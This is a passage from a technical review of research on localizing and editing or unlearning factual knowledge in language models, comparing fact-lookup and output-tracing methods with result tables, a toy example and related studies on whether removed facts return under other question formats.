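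The chosen learning rates differ even in that three-way comparison. Across three models and four tasks, fact-lookup training used a higher rate than whole-model training in 10 of 12 cases, often by a factor of four or more. A higher rate generally moves each weight further in 50 steps, and a bigger change might be harder to undo wherever it is made, so some of the advantage over whole-model training could come from step size. Step size is a weaker explanation for the advantage over causal tracing, which used the same rate as fact lookup in seven cases, a higher one in three and a lower one in two.

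The choice of $\lambda_1$ mattered much less. On 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-7B, the fact-lookup edit's total score stayed between 3.483 and 3.525 for values from 0.1 to 5. The run with $\lambda_1 = 1$ scored 3.483, while an apparently identical run in the learning-rate sweep scored 3.507, so chance differences between runs account for much of that range.

### Results in the trained format

When the question has the same wording as in training, the localization makes almost no difference. These are the Gemma-7B results on 16 CounterFact facts at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which was the best rate for causal tracing and the whole model, and for fact lookup too:

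| Set | Old answer | New answer | Other facts kept | Pile accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.528 |
| Causal tracing | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.536 |

If anything, fact lookup does slightly worse, but the difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Guo and colleagues expected this because training directly optimizes these numbers, and they report roughly equal results in this format for all nine sets on all the editing tasks. A test in the trained format therefore can't distinguish a removed fact from a blocked answer, so evidence favoring fact lookup has to come from other question formats, retraining and probes.

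The sweep does show that restricting training to part of the network makes a badly chosen learning rate less damaging, though that part doesn't have to be the lookup layers. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, training the whole model reduced accuracy on the other facts to 0.092 and Pile accuracy to 0.046. At the same rate, accuracy on the other facts was 0.822 after the fact-lookup edit and 0.846 after the causal-tracing edit.

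The unlearning results vary more. After training to forget basketball, the model still named the right sport for 95.2% of basketball players when training could change only random components, and for 20.1% when causal tracing selected the components. The figure was at most 0.2% when fact lookup or attribution patching selected them, and when training could change all MLPs or the whole model. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged only from 0.595 for the whole model to 0.613 for fact lookup. With random components, the model barely forgot basketball, so its score in another question format can't show whether forgetting carries over.

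An untuned learning rate may explain these failures. The figures are identical to those in Guo and colleagues' October version, which used a single rate of $10^{-5}$ for the sports tasks. That version had a worse problem with the 16 athletes whose sport was changed to golf. The edited model still gave the original sport 58.6% of the time with causal tracing, 44.7% with attribution patching and 35.4% with whole-model training, compared with 0.1% for fact lookup. The December version, with tuned rates and a revised task, no longer has such gaps in its editing results. Some of fact lookup's original advantage therefore probably came from a learning rate that happened to suit it.

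### Weight masks

Fine-tuning can slightly change every weight in a set, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of two edits. Guo and colleagues therefore tried a second kind of edit, which only deletes weights. Each weight $\theta_i$ in the localization gets a mask value $m_i$, and the model computes with $m_i\theta_i$. Training changes only the mask. A value of 1 keeps a weight and a value of 0 removes it, so the size of the edit is the number of zeros.

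A strict choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) trained a continuous score for each weight and rounded it when running the model. Their loss favors deletions that remove the target facts, preserve everything else and affect few weights. In GPT-2 models, deleting about 1.4% of the maskable weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts, by 591 on the target WordNet facts and by 0.5 on ordinary text. Deleting the same number at random raised it by only 24 on the target facts. The researchers searched only the upper half of the layers, where the three-stage account would mostly place extraction, so a successful deletion alone doesn't show where a fact enters the residual stream.

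*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) instead used a mask to choose which fine-tuned weights to copy into the original model. Guo and colleagues cite both works for their own masking method. They add an L1 penalty on the mask values, with a coefficient of $10^{-7}$, to the unlearning loss. They train for 50 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01, using plain stochastic gradient descent, which needs less memory than AdamW. After each update, they clip the mask values to between 0 and 1. Finally, they round the values at several thresholds, which gives edits of different sizes from the same trained mask.

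In the trained format, the masks for causal tracing and attribution patching brought accuracy on basketball players to zero with far fewer deleted weights than the fact-lookup mask needed, so output tracing is more efficient by that measure. On the 16 athletes, causal tracing again reached 0%, while fact lookup and the whole model ended near 33%, the rate for guessing among three sports. The 33% may be the better result, because a model that has lost the fact should sometimes guess correctly. A model that is never right either avoids all three sports or still has enough information to avoid the correct one.

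## Why the two methods pick different components

In the trained format, edits work about equally well whichever components training may change. The case for fact lookup therefore depends on what an edit leaves behind in the model. Guo and colleagues have an explanation for why output tracing should leave more behind, which they offer partly in reply to earlier work that had found localization unhelpful for editing. It has five steps:

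1. Fact lookup is spread over several MLP layers, and each contributes a little.
2. Extraction depends on a small number of components that many facts share.
3. A score based on the model's output is therefore higher for extraction components than for lookup layers.
4. Editing an extraction component changes the answer but leaves the attribute in the residual stream.
5. A different question format can reach the attribute through other components, and a little retraining can repair the edited ones.

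### A toy example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose six lookup layers each write 0.5 units of "basketball" into the residual stream at "James". An extraction head reads the total of 3.0 and multiplies it by 2, giving "basketball" a logit of 6. A second head reads the same total when the question is multiple choice.

| Change to the model | "Basketball" in the stream | Logit on the usual prompt | Seen by the multiple-choice head |
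|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Remove one lookup layer | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Remove the extraction head | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Remove all six lookup layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the head lowers the model's output by 6 and removing a lookup layer lowers it by 1, so output tracing ranks the head first. Attribution patching gives the same scores because everything in this model is linear. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for a lookup layer and 6 × 1 = 6 for the head. But editing the head doesn't affect the multiple-choice head, which still receives the full input of 3.0.

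Together, the six lookup layers contribute exactly as much as the head. They score low only because the method removes them one at a time. The difference would disappear if the method patched them as a group, as Meng and colleagues did with their windows of ten layers. It would also disappear if six heads shared the extraction, each multiplying the total by 1/3, because removing any one of them would then reduce the output by 1. Output tracing therefore gives higher scores to whichever stage is concentrated in fewer components, whether that is lookup or extraction.

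The example also shows why retraining might undo an edit. The head's multiplier is a single number that applies to every basketball player. If an edit sets it to zero, retraining the model on LeBron James alone brings back Tim Duncan's sport too, because the edit left "basketball" in the stream at Duncan's name. If the edit had instead removed what the lookup layers write for each player, restoring LeBron James's entries would not bring back Duncan's sport.

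Because the head is shared, however, setting the multiplier to zero also removes "basketball" for players in the retain set. To change only LeBron James's answer, the edit has to make the head respond differently to his name than to Duncan's. This is possible, since the stream at his name also contains information about who he is, but it requires changing more than one number. The argument is therefore simplest when the forget set is a whole sport.

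Training the whole model is an intermediate case. Let $w$ be the head's multiplier and $a_{i,n}$ the amount that lookup layer $i$ writes for athlete $n$, so that the logit is $z_n = w\sum_i a_{i,n}$. Suppose training lowers the logits of $N$ athletes at once, and changes every number in proportion to its gradient, with step size $\eta$. To first order, each athlete's logit changes by

$$\Delta z_n \approx -\eta\,(9N + 24)$$

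The $9N$ comes from the head. Its gradient is $3N$, because each of the $N$ athletes contributes 3.0, and any change in $w$ changes the logit by three times as much. The 24 comes from the six lookup layers, each of which has a gradient of 2 and changes the logit by twice its own change. With one athlete, the lookup layers account for most of the change (24 out of 33). With 16 athletes, the head accounts for 144 out of 168, because every forgotten fact adds to the gradient of the shared head, while only one fact contributes to the gradient of each lookup entry. Facts in the retain set push the multiplier back up, so the head would account for less of the change when the forgotten athletes are few and scattered. But when fine-tuning can update every component, much of the forgetting may well happen in the extraction stage, even if nobody has used output tracing to choose components.

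### Which MLPs score highest

Guo and colleagues checked whether output tracing really does favor later layers, by plotting the score of each MLP in each model.

| Model | Attribution patching | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Later MLPs | Later MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Later MLPs | Includes early lookup MLPs |
| Llama-3-8B | Later MLPs | Some early MLPs for sports, later ones for CounterFact |

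Attribution patching matches the argument's prediction in all three models, on both sports and CounterFact. Causal tracing matches it only some of the time, even though attribution patching is supposed to approximate the kind of effect that causal tracing measures. If the two methods disagree about which layers matter, attribution patching's tendency to select late layers may come partly from approximation errors. Zhang and Wang found these errors to be large on factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B. The two methods may also have used different corruptions, which would give different scores even without approximation errors.

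Other researchers, including Meng and colleagues, have also identified relatively early layers with causal tracing. In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Agrawal and Huang (2025) applied it to OLMo, a family of open models, and identified layers 0 to 5. So scoring components by their effect on the output doesn't always lead to the extraction stage. The result seems to depend on the model, on which token positions the experimenter restores, and on whether they restore layers singly or in groups.

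### What the selected sets contain

For 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B, Guo and colleagues also measured the percentage of each mechanism's parameters that falls inside each set.

| Set | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 50.0% | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Causal tracing | 30.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% |
| Fact lookup | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The lookup mechanism here consists of eleven MLPs, in layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17. Dividing the parameter counts by the size of one MLP shows that the extraction mechanism has ten MLPs. Attribution patching therefore selected the equivalent of six extraction MLPs and one lookup MLP, while causal tracing selected the equivalent of three extraction MLPs and four lookup MLPs.

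Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so eleven MLPs drawn at random would include about 2.6 of the extraction MLPs and 2.9 of the lookup MLPs. Compared with that, attribution patching is clearly skewed towards extraction, while causal tracing is close to a random draw and, if anything, leans towards lookup. Guo and colleagues did this count on Gemma-2-9B, which is the only one of their three models where causal tracing gives lookup layers high scores on CounterFact. In Gemma-7B or Llama-3-8B, the causal-tracing set would presumably contain more extraction MLPs and fewer lookup MLPs.

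The counts also bear on whether extraction is concentrated. The extraction heads are only a small part of the mechanism, but there are ten extraction MLPs against eleven for lookup. In the toy example, a stage spread over ten layers would have no advantage over one spread over eleven, unless a few of the ten accounted for most of the extraction. In the October version, Guo and colleagues wrote that output tracing targets attention heads with high direct importance, and in December they changed this to extraction components in general. The October wording fits concentration better, but heads make up about 1% of the parameters in the attribution-patching set, so most of the parameters that training can change in that set are in MLPs.

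If the two output-tracing sets are the same size as the fact-lookup set, more than a third of the components in each belong to neither mechanism. The argument doesn't cover what these components do or what happens when training changes them.

### Where the edits fall

Training is allowed to change any component in a set, but it might change only some of them. To examine this, Guo and colleagues rounded each weight mask so that it deleted about 6 million weights, then counted how many of the deleted weights belonged to each mechanism.

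| Set that the mask may change | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.60% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Causal tracing | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Whole model | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Fact lookup | 0% | 0% | 0.55% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that output tracing and whole-model training both change extraction more than lookup. The results for the extraction heads support this well in two of three cases. When the mask could delete any weight in the model, it deleted extraction-head weights at more than ten times the rate of MLP weights. With attribution patching, it deleted extraction-head weights at about five times the rate of lookup weights. With causal tracing, however, it deleted a slightly smaller share of the extraction heads than of the lookup MLPs.

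For MLPs, the differences are tiny. A mask confined to the causal-tracing set deleted 0.15% of the extraction MLPs' weights and 0.13% of the lookup MLPs' weights. This gap seems unlikely to explain a large difference in how well an edit lasts. When the mask could change all MLPs and no heads, it deleted slightly more from the lookup MLPs than from the extraction MLPs.

Attribution patching selected only one layer's worth of lookup weights and six layers' worth of extraction-MLP weights, but its mask deleted nearly as many weights from the first group as from the second. It deleted 1.35% of the available lookup weights, compared with 0.24% of the available extraction-MLP weights. With causal tracing, the mask deleted a smaller share of the available lookup weights (0.35%) than of the available extraction-MLP weights (0.48%). So training doesn't consistently delete a smaller share of lookup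 weights when they are available. With attribution patching, the main limit on lookup deletions was how few lookup weights were available.

In every row except the last, about half of the deleted weights lie outside both mechanisms. The number of deleted weights is also a crude measure of an edit, because some weights matter far more than others. Guo and colleagues point out that the table cannot be used to test fact lookup, because a mask confined to lookup layers can only delete weights there.

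Deletions also don't show where a fine-tuned model retrieves its new answer. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) ask whether a fact learned in fine-tuning is extracted when the model processes the entity, recalled just before the prediction, or handled by several separate heuristics. They consider activation patching poorly suited to answering this question. A new answer for LeBron James's sport is also learned in fine-tuning, so the same uncertainty applies to it.

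### Smaller edits that last less well

*Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the work, reports that automated localizations needed smaller edits to achieve unlearning than the manual one, but were "much less robust". This supports the idea that some parts of the network offer a shortcut. Similarly, in the toy example, changing one multiplier is enough to suppress the answer to the usual prompt through the head, while the lookup route requires changing all six layers. The mask training rewards small edits, so it should find such a shortcut if the set contains one.

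Which method is more parameter-efficient depends on how success is measured. Output tracing needs fewer deletions to remove the answer in the trained format, but fact lookup does better for a given number of deletions when the test is multiple choice. The later versions can therefore describe fact lookup as more parameter-efficient without contradicting the output-tracing result.

A simpler explanation for part of the workshop finding is that a small change is easier to undo than a large one, wherever it is made. But fact lookup still did better on multiple-choice questions when the number of deleted weights was equal, which counts against this explanation. Guo and colleagues found no significant results on reworded CounterFact prompts at equal size, however, so the advantage doesn't appear on every test.

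### What an edit leaves in the stream

The claim that the attribute stays in the residual stream is the easiest part of the argument to defend. After editing the model to change individual athletes' sports, Guo and colleagues trained probes on unedited athletes and used them to read the sports of the edited ones. When causal tracing was used to choose which components to edit, the probes still recovered the original sport in early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. Their accuracy was lowest after the fact-lookup edit.

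Some of this result is unavoidable. If an edit changes nothing before layer 10, for example, the activations there stay the same, and a probe on them must succeed as often as it did before. Its success confirms that the old sport is still present, but not that any later component can use it. A late edit could erase the sport at the name position by adding its negative before the extraction heads read it. The probe would then still find the sport in early layers, even though the model could not use it to answer a multiple-choice question.

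A better test is whether edits last longer when the set contains more of the lookup mechanism. The October results allow a rough version of this test because they used the same model and the same 16 facts as the count of each set's contents. After the edit, the model chose the old answer on multiple-choice questions 94.4% of the time with attribution patching, whose set contained 9.1% of the lookup parameters. It did so 48.1% of the time with causal tracing, whose set contained 36.4% of them, and 29.5% with fact lookup, whose set contained all of them. Guessing would give 25%. The argument predicts this order, though three sets would fall into it by chance one time in six. The set of all MLPs also contains every lookup layer, and it did slightly worse than fact lookup, at 39.0%. This fits the idea that training uses the lookup layers less thoroughly when it can also change extraction.

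In Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing found more of the lookup mechanism than attribution patching did, and the edit based on it carried over better to multiple-choice questions. This supports the claim that targeting the lookup mechanism makes edits last, although causal tracing's share of lookup layers counts against the claim about scoring.

### Old answers that return after an edit

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence about which components bring an old answer back in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They study what they call superficial editing, where a model gives the new answer to the original prompt but returns to the old one when extra text comes first. For example, after they changed a model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, it completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but went back to Biden if the prompt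 began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Their other prefixes were a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer and the old answer repeated several times.

Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods on Llama and Qwen models. With the Wikipedia prefix, Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit, a recent method, gave the old answer in 72.5% of CounterFact cases. The rate was 55.0% for ROME (Meng and colleagues' 2022 method) and 52.8% for its successor, MEMIT. Xie and colleagues built the dataset from cases in which a prefix had already made at least one of three editing methods fail, so these rates don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

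To find the components responsible, they ran the edited model with and without the prefix, and copied the residual stream at one position and layer from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Copying at the subject's last token mattered mostly in early layers, where it made the new answer less likely. Copying at the prompt's last token mattered mostly in late layers, where the old answer became more likely than the new one. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to each component's output to get word probabilities. Certain late attention layers sharply raised the probability of the old answer, while MLP outputs at the last token gave it a lower probability than their inputs did.

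Xie and colleagues then switched off individual heads whose output, read this way, gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In Llama-3-8B after a ROME edit, this reduced the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points. The heads therefore cause part of the reversal, but the old answer was still more likely than the new one on average in all six combinations of model and method.

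Xie and colleagues also split the heads' output matrices into directions, called singular vectors, and looked for the ones that contributed most to the old answer. Removing the top 10% in the same model reduced the old answer from 61.4% to 48.6%. These directions decoded to the old answer far more often than to the new one, but this is weak evidence because the team had selected them for promoting the old answer.

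Late attention heads can restore an answer that an edit appeared to replace. This partly fits Guo and colleagues' argument, since it would be expected if editing leaves the old attribute somewhere in the model. However, ROME and MEMIT write to early or middle MLP layers, not to extraction heads, so editing MLPs near the lookup stage is not enough to prevent a reversal.

The toy example suggests one reason. Suppose an edit makes one lookup layer write 4 units of "baseball" instead of 0.5 units of "basketball". The other five layers still write a total of 2.5 units of "basketball", so the head gives "baseball" a logit of 8 and "basketball" a logit of 5. If a prefix halves the amount of "baseball", its logit drops to 4 and "basketball" wins. Xie and colleagues found that the prefix suppressed the new answer at the subject, especially in layers 5 to 15 of Llama. On this account, the remedy is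 to train all the lookup layers until the old sport is gone, as Guo and colleagues propose.

But the account also implies that the old answer should overtake the new one at the subject, and Xie and colleagues didn't observe this. In early layers, the old answer ranked behind the new one even with the prefix present, and they infer that hardly any of the old knowledge accumulates at the subject. That inference is weak, because the attention heads in Geva and colleagues' experiments extracted answers that ranked far from the top. Still, given the low rank, the heads could be getting the old answer from somewhere else.

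The prefix is an obvious possible explanation. All three kinds name or describe the old answer, so a late head could copy "Joe Biden" from the prompt, and the reversal would then be weak evidence of what the edit left in the weights. Copying is a less likely explanation in a smaller experiment on unlearning, which used optimized suffixes that don't have to contain the answer. Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 50 targets, then searched automatically for suffixes that made the model answer again. This gave them 50 questions about 26 targets. Removing the top 10% of the singular vectors they identified in selected heads, most of them in late layers, cut the probability of the old answer from 54.0% to 29.0%. The experiment covers only one small model and one unlearning method.

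The attention heads' weights are another possible source, since Geva and colleagues found that some heads encode facts themselves. Xie and colleagues suggest modifying the later attention layers or steering their outputs, nearly the opposite of what Guo and colleagues recommend. If the heads only read a leftover attribute, changing those layers would block one route to the attribute but leave it available through others. If the heads store part of the fact, editing the lookup MLPs alone would not be enough, and the heads would have to be changed too.

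## Whether the removed facts come back in another question format

If an edit only blocks the usual route to a fact, the fact should reappear when someone asks for it in another way. Guo and colleagues checked for this with four kinds of prompt:

- **Multiple choice.** After some worked examples, the model has to pick LeBron James's sport from football, baseball, basketball and golf. For CounterFact, the options are the true answer, the false answer that the edit put in its place, and two more wrong answers written by a language model, in random order.
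- **Paraphrases.** These ask for an edited CounterFact fact in different words. The answer itself has the same wording as before.
- **Neighbouring facts.** If an edit moves the Space Needle out of Seattle, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks there. These prompts detect edits that spread too far.
- **Soft prompts.** A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors added to the end of the question, which needn't correspond to any words. Guo and colleagues trained such vectors to bring back the old answers for half of the forget set, then tested them on the other half.

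They consider multiple choice more informative than paraphrases, because a paraphrase may use the same extraction components as the original prompt. Unlearning methods also often fail multiple-choice tests. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that forgetting tends not to carry over to answers that express the same content in tokens absent from the unlearning data. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found weaker forgetting on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions than on true/false ones.

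### Unlearning basketball

These are the results for Gemma-7B after it was trained to forget the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns show how often it still gave the right sport for basketball players whom Guo and colleagues had held out of training.

| Set that training may change | Trained format | Multiple choice | Other sports kept | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
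| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |

The large gap is between the fact-lookup and output-tracing edits. The attribution-patching edit removed the answer completely in the trained format, but the model still chose "basketball" in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Editing random components removed almost none of the facts, and the rate for that model was 82.2%. So both output-tracing edits left the multiple-choice answers roughly unchanged.

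The gap between fact lookup and whole-model training is only 9 percentage points. If about a third of the 1,567 athletes play basketball, the held-out group has around 100 players, so the gap is about nine players. The table has no error bars, and whole-model training might have come out ahead in another run. The table is good evidence against restricting training to the output-tracing sets, but weak evidence that training only the lookup layers is better than training the whole model.

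The October version has a better random control, in an experiment that trained the model to say every basketball player plays golf. This time, training the random set did teach the model the edit, and it gave the old sport only 1.8% of the time in the trained format. On multiple-choice questions, it still chose "basketball" 83.9% of the time. The rate was similar for attribution patching (81.5%) and causal tracing (86.6%), but much lower for fact lookup (25.7%), all MLPs (36.3%) and the whole model (37.6%).

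Output tracing therefore did about as badly as choosing components at random. The three edits that carried over best were those in which training could change every lookup layer. This supports the idea that an edit has to change the lookup layers, but it doesn't show that output tracing does badly because it selects extraction components, since random selection did about as badly without favoring them. In the December version, with tuned learning rates and three models, fact lookup was still the best on this task, but Guo and colleagues describe its lead as slight.

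### Scores below chance

A model that had never learned who plays basketball would presumably guess among the four options and score about 25%. The fact-lookup edit scored 11%, which is too low by the standard that Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) set out in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. They argue that after real removal a model should be as uncertain as one trained without the fact, so it should give the options almost equal probability.

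Suppose the model still recalls the sport for a share $k$ of the players, guesses evenly for a share $g$, and avoids "basketball" for the rest. Its score is then

$$s = k + \frac{g}{4}$$

For the fact-lookup edit, $s = 0.11$, so $g$ can be at most 0.44 and the model must avoid "basketball" for at least 56% of the players. That minimum is 22% for the whole-model edit and zero for the all-MLP edit, which scored 27.9%. If the goal is to match a model that never knew the facts, the ranking of the three edits reverses. The all-MLP edit is 3 points from chance, the whole-model edit is 5 points away, and the fact-lookup edit is 14 points away.

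This is an inference, because nobody has trained a version of Gemma-7B without these facts for comparison. Such a model might also guess unevenly. If it ruled out golf, it would score about 33%, and the score after the fact-lookup edit would be even further from that.

Little in the training reinforced predicting the word "basketball", so the model could learn to avoid it. The aim was to forget every basketball player, so the retain set contained only baseball and football players. Only the loss on ordinary text from the Pile rewarded the model for predicting the word. The forgetting also carried over to players the model hadn't seen in training, which suggests that it learned something about basketball in general.

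Another possible explanation, specific to fact-lookup edits, is that training changes how the model reads the answer options. The early MLP layers process every token in the prompt, including the word "basketball" in the list of options, so training them could make the model less likely to pick that option, whatever it has stored about the player. An edit confined to late layers couldn't change the early representation of the word. Editing the facts about a few basketball players and then asking multiple-choice questions about the others could test this. The October tables report accuracy on retained athletes only in the trained format.

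The score also depends on whether the model answers with a letter or a word. Making the token "basketball" less likely directly lowers the score if the answer is the word, but not if the answer is "C". *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scoring method can also change the result greatly. The researchers tested an unlearned model on questions about hazardous biology, with an optimized string of tokens before the questions. The model scored 53.9% when they took the most likely letter as its answer, but 26.3% when they checked the text it wrote.

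Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gives direct evidence that unlearning can make a correct answer less likely than it would be in a model that never learned the fact. He taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of invented people, then made them forget 48 of these people. Because the facts were invented, he could also train comparison models that had never seen them. In GPT-2, a comparison model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or about one in 8,000. After unlearning with negative preference optimization, the averages for two runs were −33 and −36, or less than one in 100 trillion.

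Some of that drop was general damage, since the unlearned models also gave lower probabilities to the cities of people they had never been taught about. But the drop was 8 to 10 units larger for the forgotten people's cities. The same pattern appeared in every unlearned model Kaleem tested. None of them was trained with the loss $-\log(1-p)$, which Guo and colleagues chose partly to avoid pushing answers this far down, so the effect in Gemma-7B could be smaller.

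The probabilities of all four options would help distinguish guessing from avoidance. A model that guesses evenly among all four has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, while one that avoids one option and guesses evenly among the other three has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Sun and colleagues use entropy in their multiple-choice tests. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that avoids "basketball" for most players from one that has lost the facts about some players and gives confident wrong answers about others.

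### Changing individual athletes

The athlete task is a better test because the forget set contains players from all three sports, and most basketball players are in the retain set. If the model avoided "basketball", it would get the retained players wrong, and the retain loss would penalize it. The December version also measures how often the model chooses the wrong sport assigned to each athlete. A model that had only lost the old answer would not do well on this measure.

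Fact-lookup editing succeeds most clearly in this task. After fact-lookup edits, three models chose the new sport on multiple-choice questions an average of more than 40 percentage points more often than after the other edits. Guo and colleagues report that no other edit carried over meaningfully, so the advantage in this task also holds over whole-model training.

Fact lookup's lead over the whole model may come partly from the learning rates. In October, Guo and colleagues used the same learning rate for every set. After they edited 16 athletes, the old sport was the answer to 15.5% of multiple-choice questions for the whole model, compared with 10.8% for fact lookup and 94.5% for causal tracing. After the December tuning, the whole model's learning rate for 64 athletes in Gemma-7B was one-fifth of fact lookup's. A lower learning rate may change the model enough to satisfy the training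 prompts but too little to affect other formats. However, the October task was also easier, because every athlete's new sport was golf.

The higher rate did cause side effects in whole-model training. In the October golf edit, whole-model training reduced MMLU to 0.573 and accuracy on other athletes to 89.0%, compared with 0.611 and 97.0% for fact lookup. Training all MLPs reduced MMLU to 0.574. A poorly chosen rate may explain much of fact lookup's apparent advantage in avoiding side effects. In the later sweep on 16 CounterFact facts, whole-model training kept 89.2% of the other facts at the October rate and 98.8% at half that rate. So the lower rate may protect the rest of the model but produce an edit that carries over less well to other question formats. If so, fact lookup helps by allowing a stronger edit for the same amount of damage.

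The October version also includes a task in which the model should forget the sports of 16 athletes without learning replacements. The fact-lookup edit scored 17.5% on multiple-choice questions about them. That is about three of the 16, which is compatible with guessing, since guessing would get four right on average. This would be expected if the much lower basketball score came from avoiding a word, although 16 athletes are too few to be sure. The all-MLP edit scored 28.1% and the whole-model edit 39.1%. The output-tracing edits scored above 90%, but they had also failed in the trained format, so their scores can't be used to judge whether forgetting carries over to another format.

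### CounterFact

For CounterFact, Guo and colleagues first edited 16 facts in Gemma-2-9B. All six edits removed the old answer completely in the trained format. The first two columns below show how often the old answer came back in other formats, and the third shows accuracy on neighbouring facts.

| Set that training may change | Multiple choice | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
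| Fact lookup | 0.295 | 0.035 | 0.733 | 0.691 |
| All MLPs | 0.390 | 0.083 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Whole model | 0.411 | 0.104 | 0.746 | 0.682 |
| Causal tracing | 0.481 | 0.032 | 0.736 | 0.692 |
| Random components | 0.651 | 0.159 | 0.757 | 0.690 |
| Attribution patching | 0.944 | 0.286 | 0.681 | 0.691 |

Fact lookup does best on multiple choice, but the edited model still gives the old answer to 29.5% of the questions. The new answer is one of the options, so a model that had fully learned the edit would choose it and almost never choose the old one. The ideal score is therefore 0%, not the 25% expected from guessing.

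On paraphrased questions, editing the components chosen by causal tracing works as well as editing the fact-lookup layers. This fits the argument that a paraphrase uses the same extraction components as the original question, so an edit to those components blocks both. Kaleem's experiments show why passing a paraphrase test is not evidence that the facts were removed. He made some models forget facts while keeping their lower layers frozen, so those layers still processed the facts exactly as before. Accuracy on paraphrased questions barely distinguished these models from ones that had never learned the facts, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

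Failing a paraphrase test is much more informative. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small models and compared many ways of unlearning them. For methods that train on a forgetting loss, 77–87% of the resulting models still showed significant knowledge of the facts on paraphrases that the loss hadn't included. Methods that changed the weights more directly, for example by restoring some MLP gate weights to their earlier values, carried over better across phrasings but damaged other knowledge. (Kaleem cites a figure of 2.82 from this work as another case of answers pushed below ignorance. It actually measures how much *lower* the loss on forgotten facts was than in a model that never learned them, so it indicates remaining knowledge.)

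In this table, fact lookup's accuracy on neighbouring facts is 73.3%, in the middle of a narrow range, and only attribution patching is clearly worse. The December version instead measures how often the model wrongly gives the edited answer for a neighbouring fact. Fact lookup had the fewest such errors on average across three models, but the differences were slight.

In the same averages, fact lookup did best of the nine sets on multiple choice, whether Guo and colleagues edited all the facts at once or in batches. It also did best on paraphrases, except that random components beat it when the edits came in batches. That exception is hard to explain if paraphrases test whether a fact is gone, but less surprising if they mostly test whether training has suppressed a particular answer. Unlearning carried over to multiple choice slightly better when the facts were edited in batches than all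 at once, but editing in batches also used twice as many training iterations.

### Comparisons at equal edit size

The weight masks allow a comparison between edits that delete the same number of weights. For basketball, the forgetting carried over to multiple choice only when the mask was confined to the lookup layers. For individual athletes, the forgetting from the other masks carried over only partly. The athlete result is stronger evidence, because a basketball mask, like the fine-tuned models, would also count as successful if the model merely avoided the word "basketball".

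Guo and colleagues also compared how much general ability the model lost with each mask for a given drop in multiple-choice accuracy. On the sports tasks, it lost the least with the fact-lookup mask. Because they had so many masks to test, they used a shortened version of MMLU, and this makes small differences less reliable. On CounterFact, the masks had almost the same effect on MMLU scores, but the fact-lookup mask preserved more of the other facts for the same amount of forgetting, in both the trained format and multiple choice.

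Matching the number of deleted weights doesn't rule out that changing the early layers affects how the model processes the answer options. Masking weights in those layers could disrupt its processing of the word "basketball", just as fine-tuning them could.

### Soft prompts

Soft prompts avoid this problem because they keep the question in its original form and add vectors optimized to bring the old answer back. They recovered little for most tasks and models. On CounterFact, and on the athletes averaged over all three models, accuracy on the held-out half of the forget set either stayed near chance or was about the same for every set.

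The athlete task in Gemma-2-9B was the exception. Soft prompts raised accuracy on the old sports to over 60% after the output-tracing edits, but accuracy stayed under 40% after the fact-lookup, whole-model and all-MLP edits. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%. Fact lookup again had no clear advantage over unrestricted training.

A trained prompt can also add information of its own. Feng and colleagues showed this by training a Llama model on the answers to the biology test, then using seven of the questions to optimize a string of tokens on that model. When they put the string before the questions for the original model, which had never seen the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Soft prompts have even more freedom because they don't have to correspond to real tokens.

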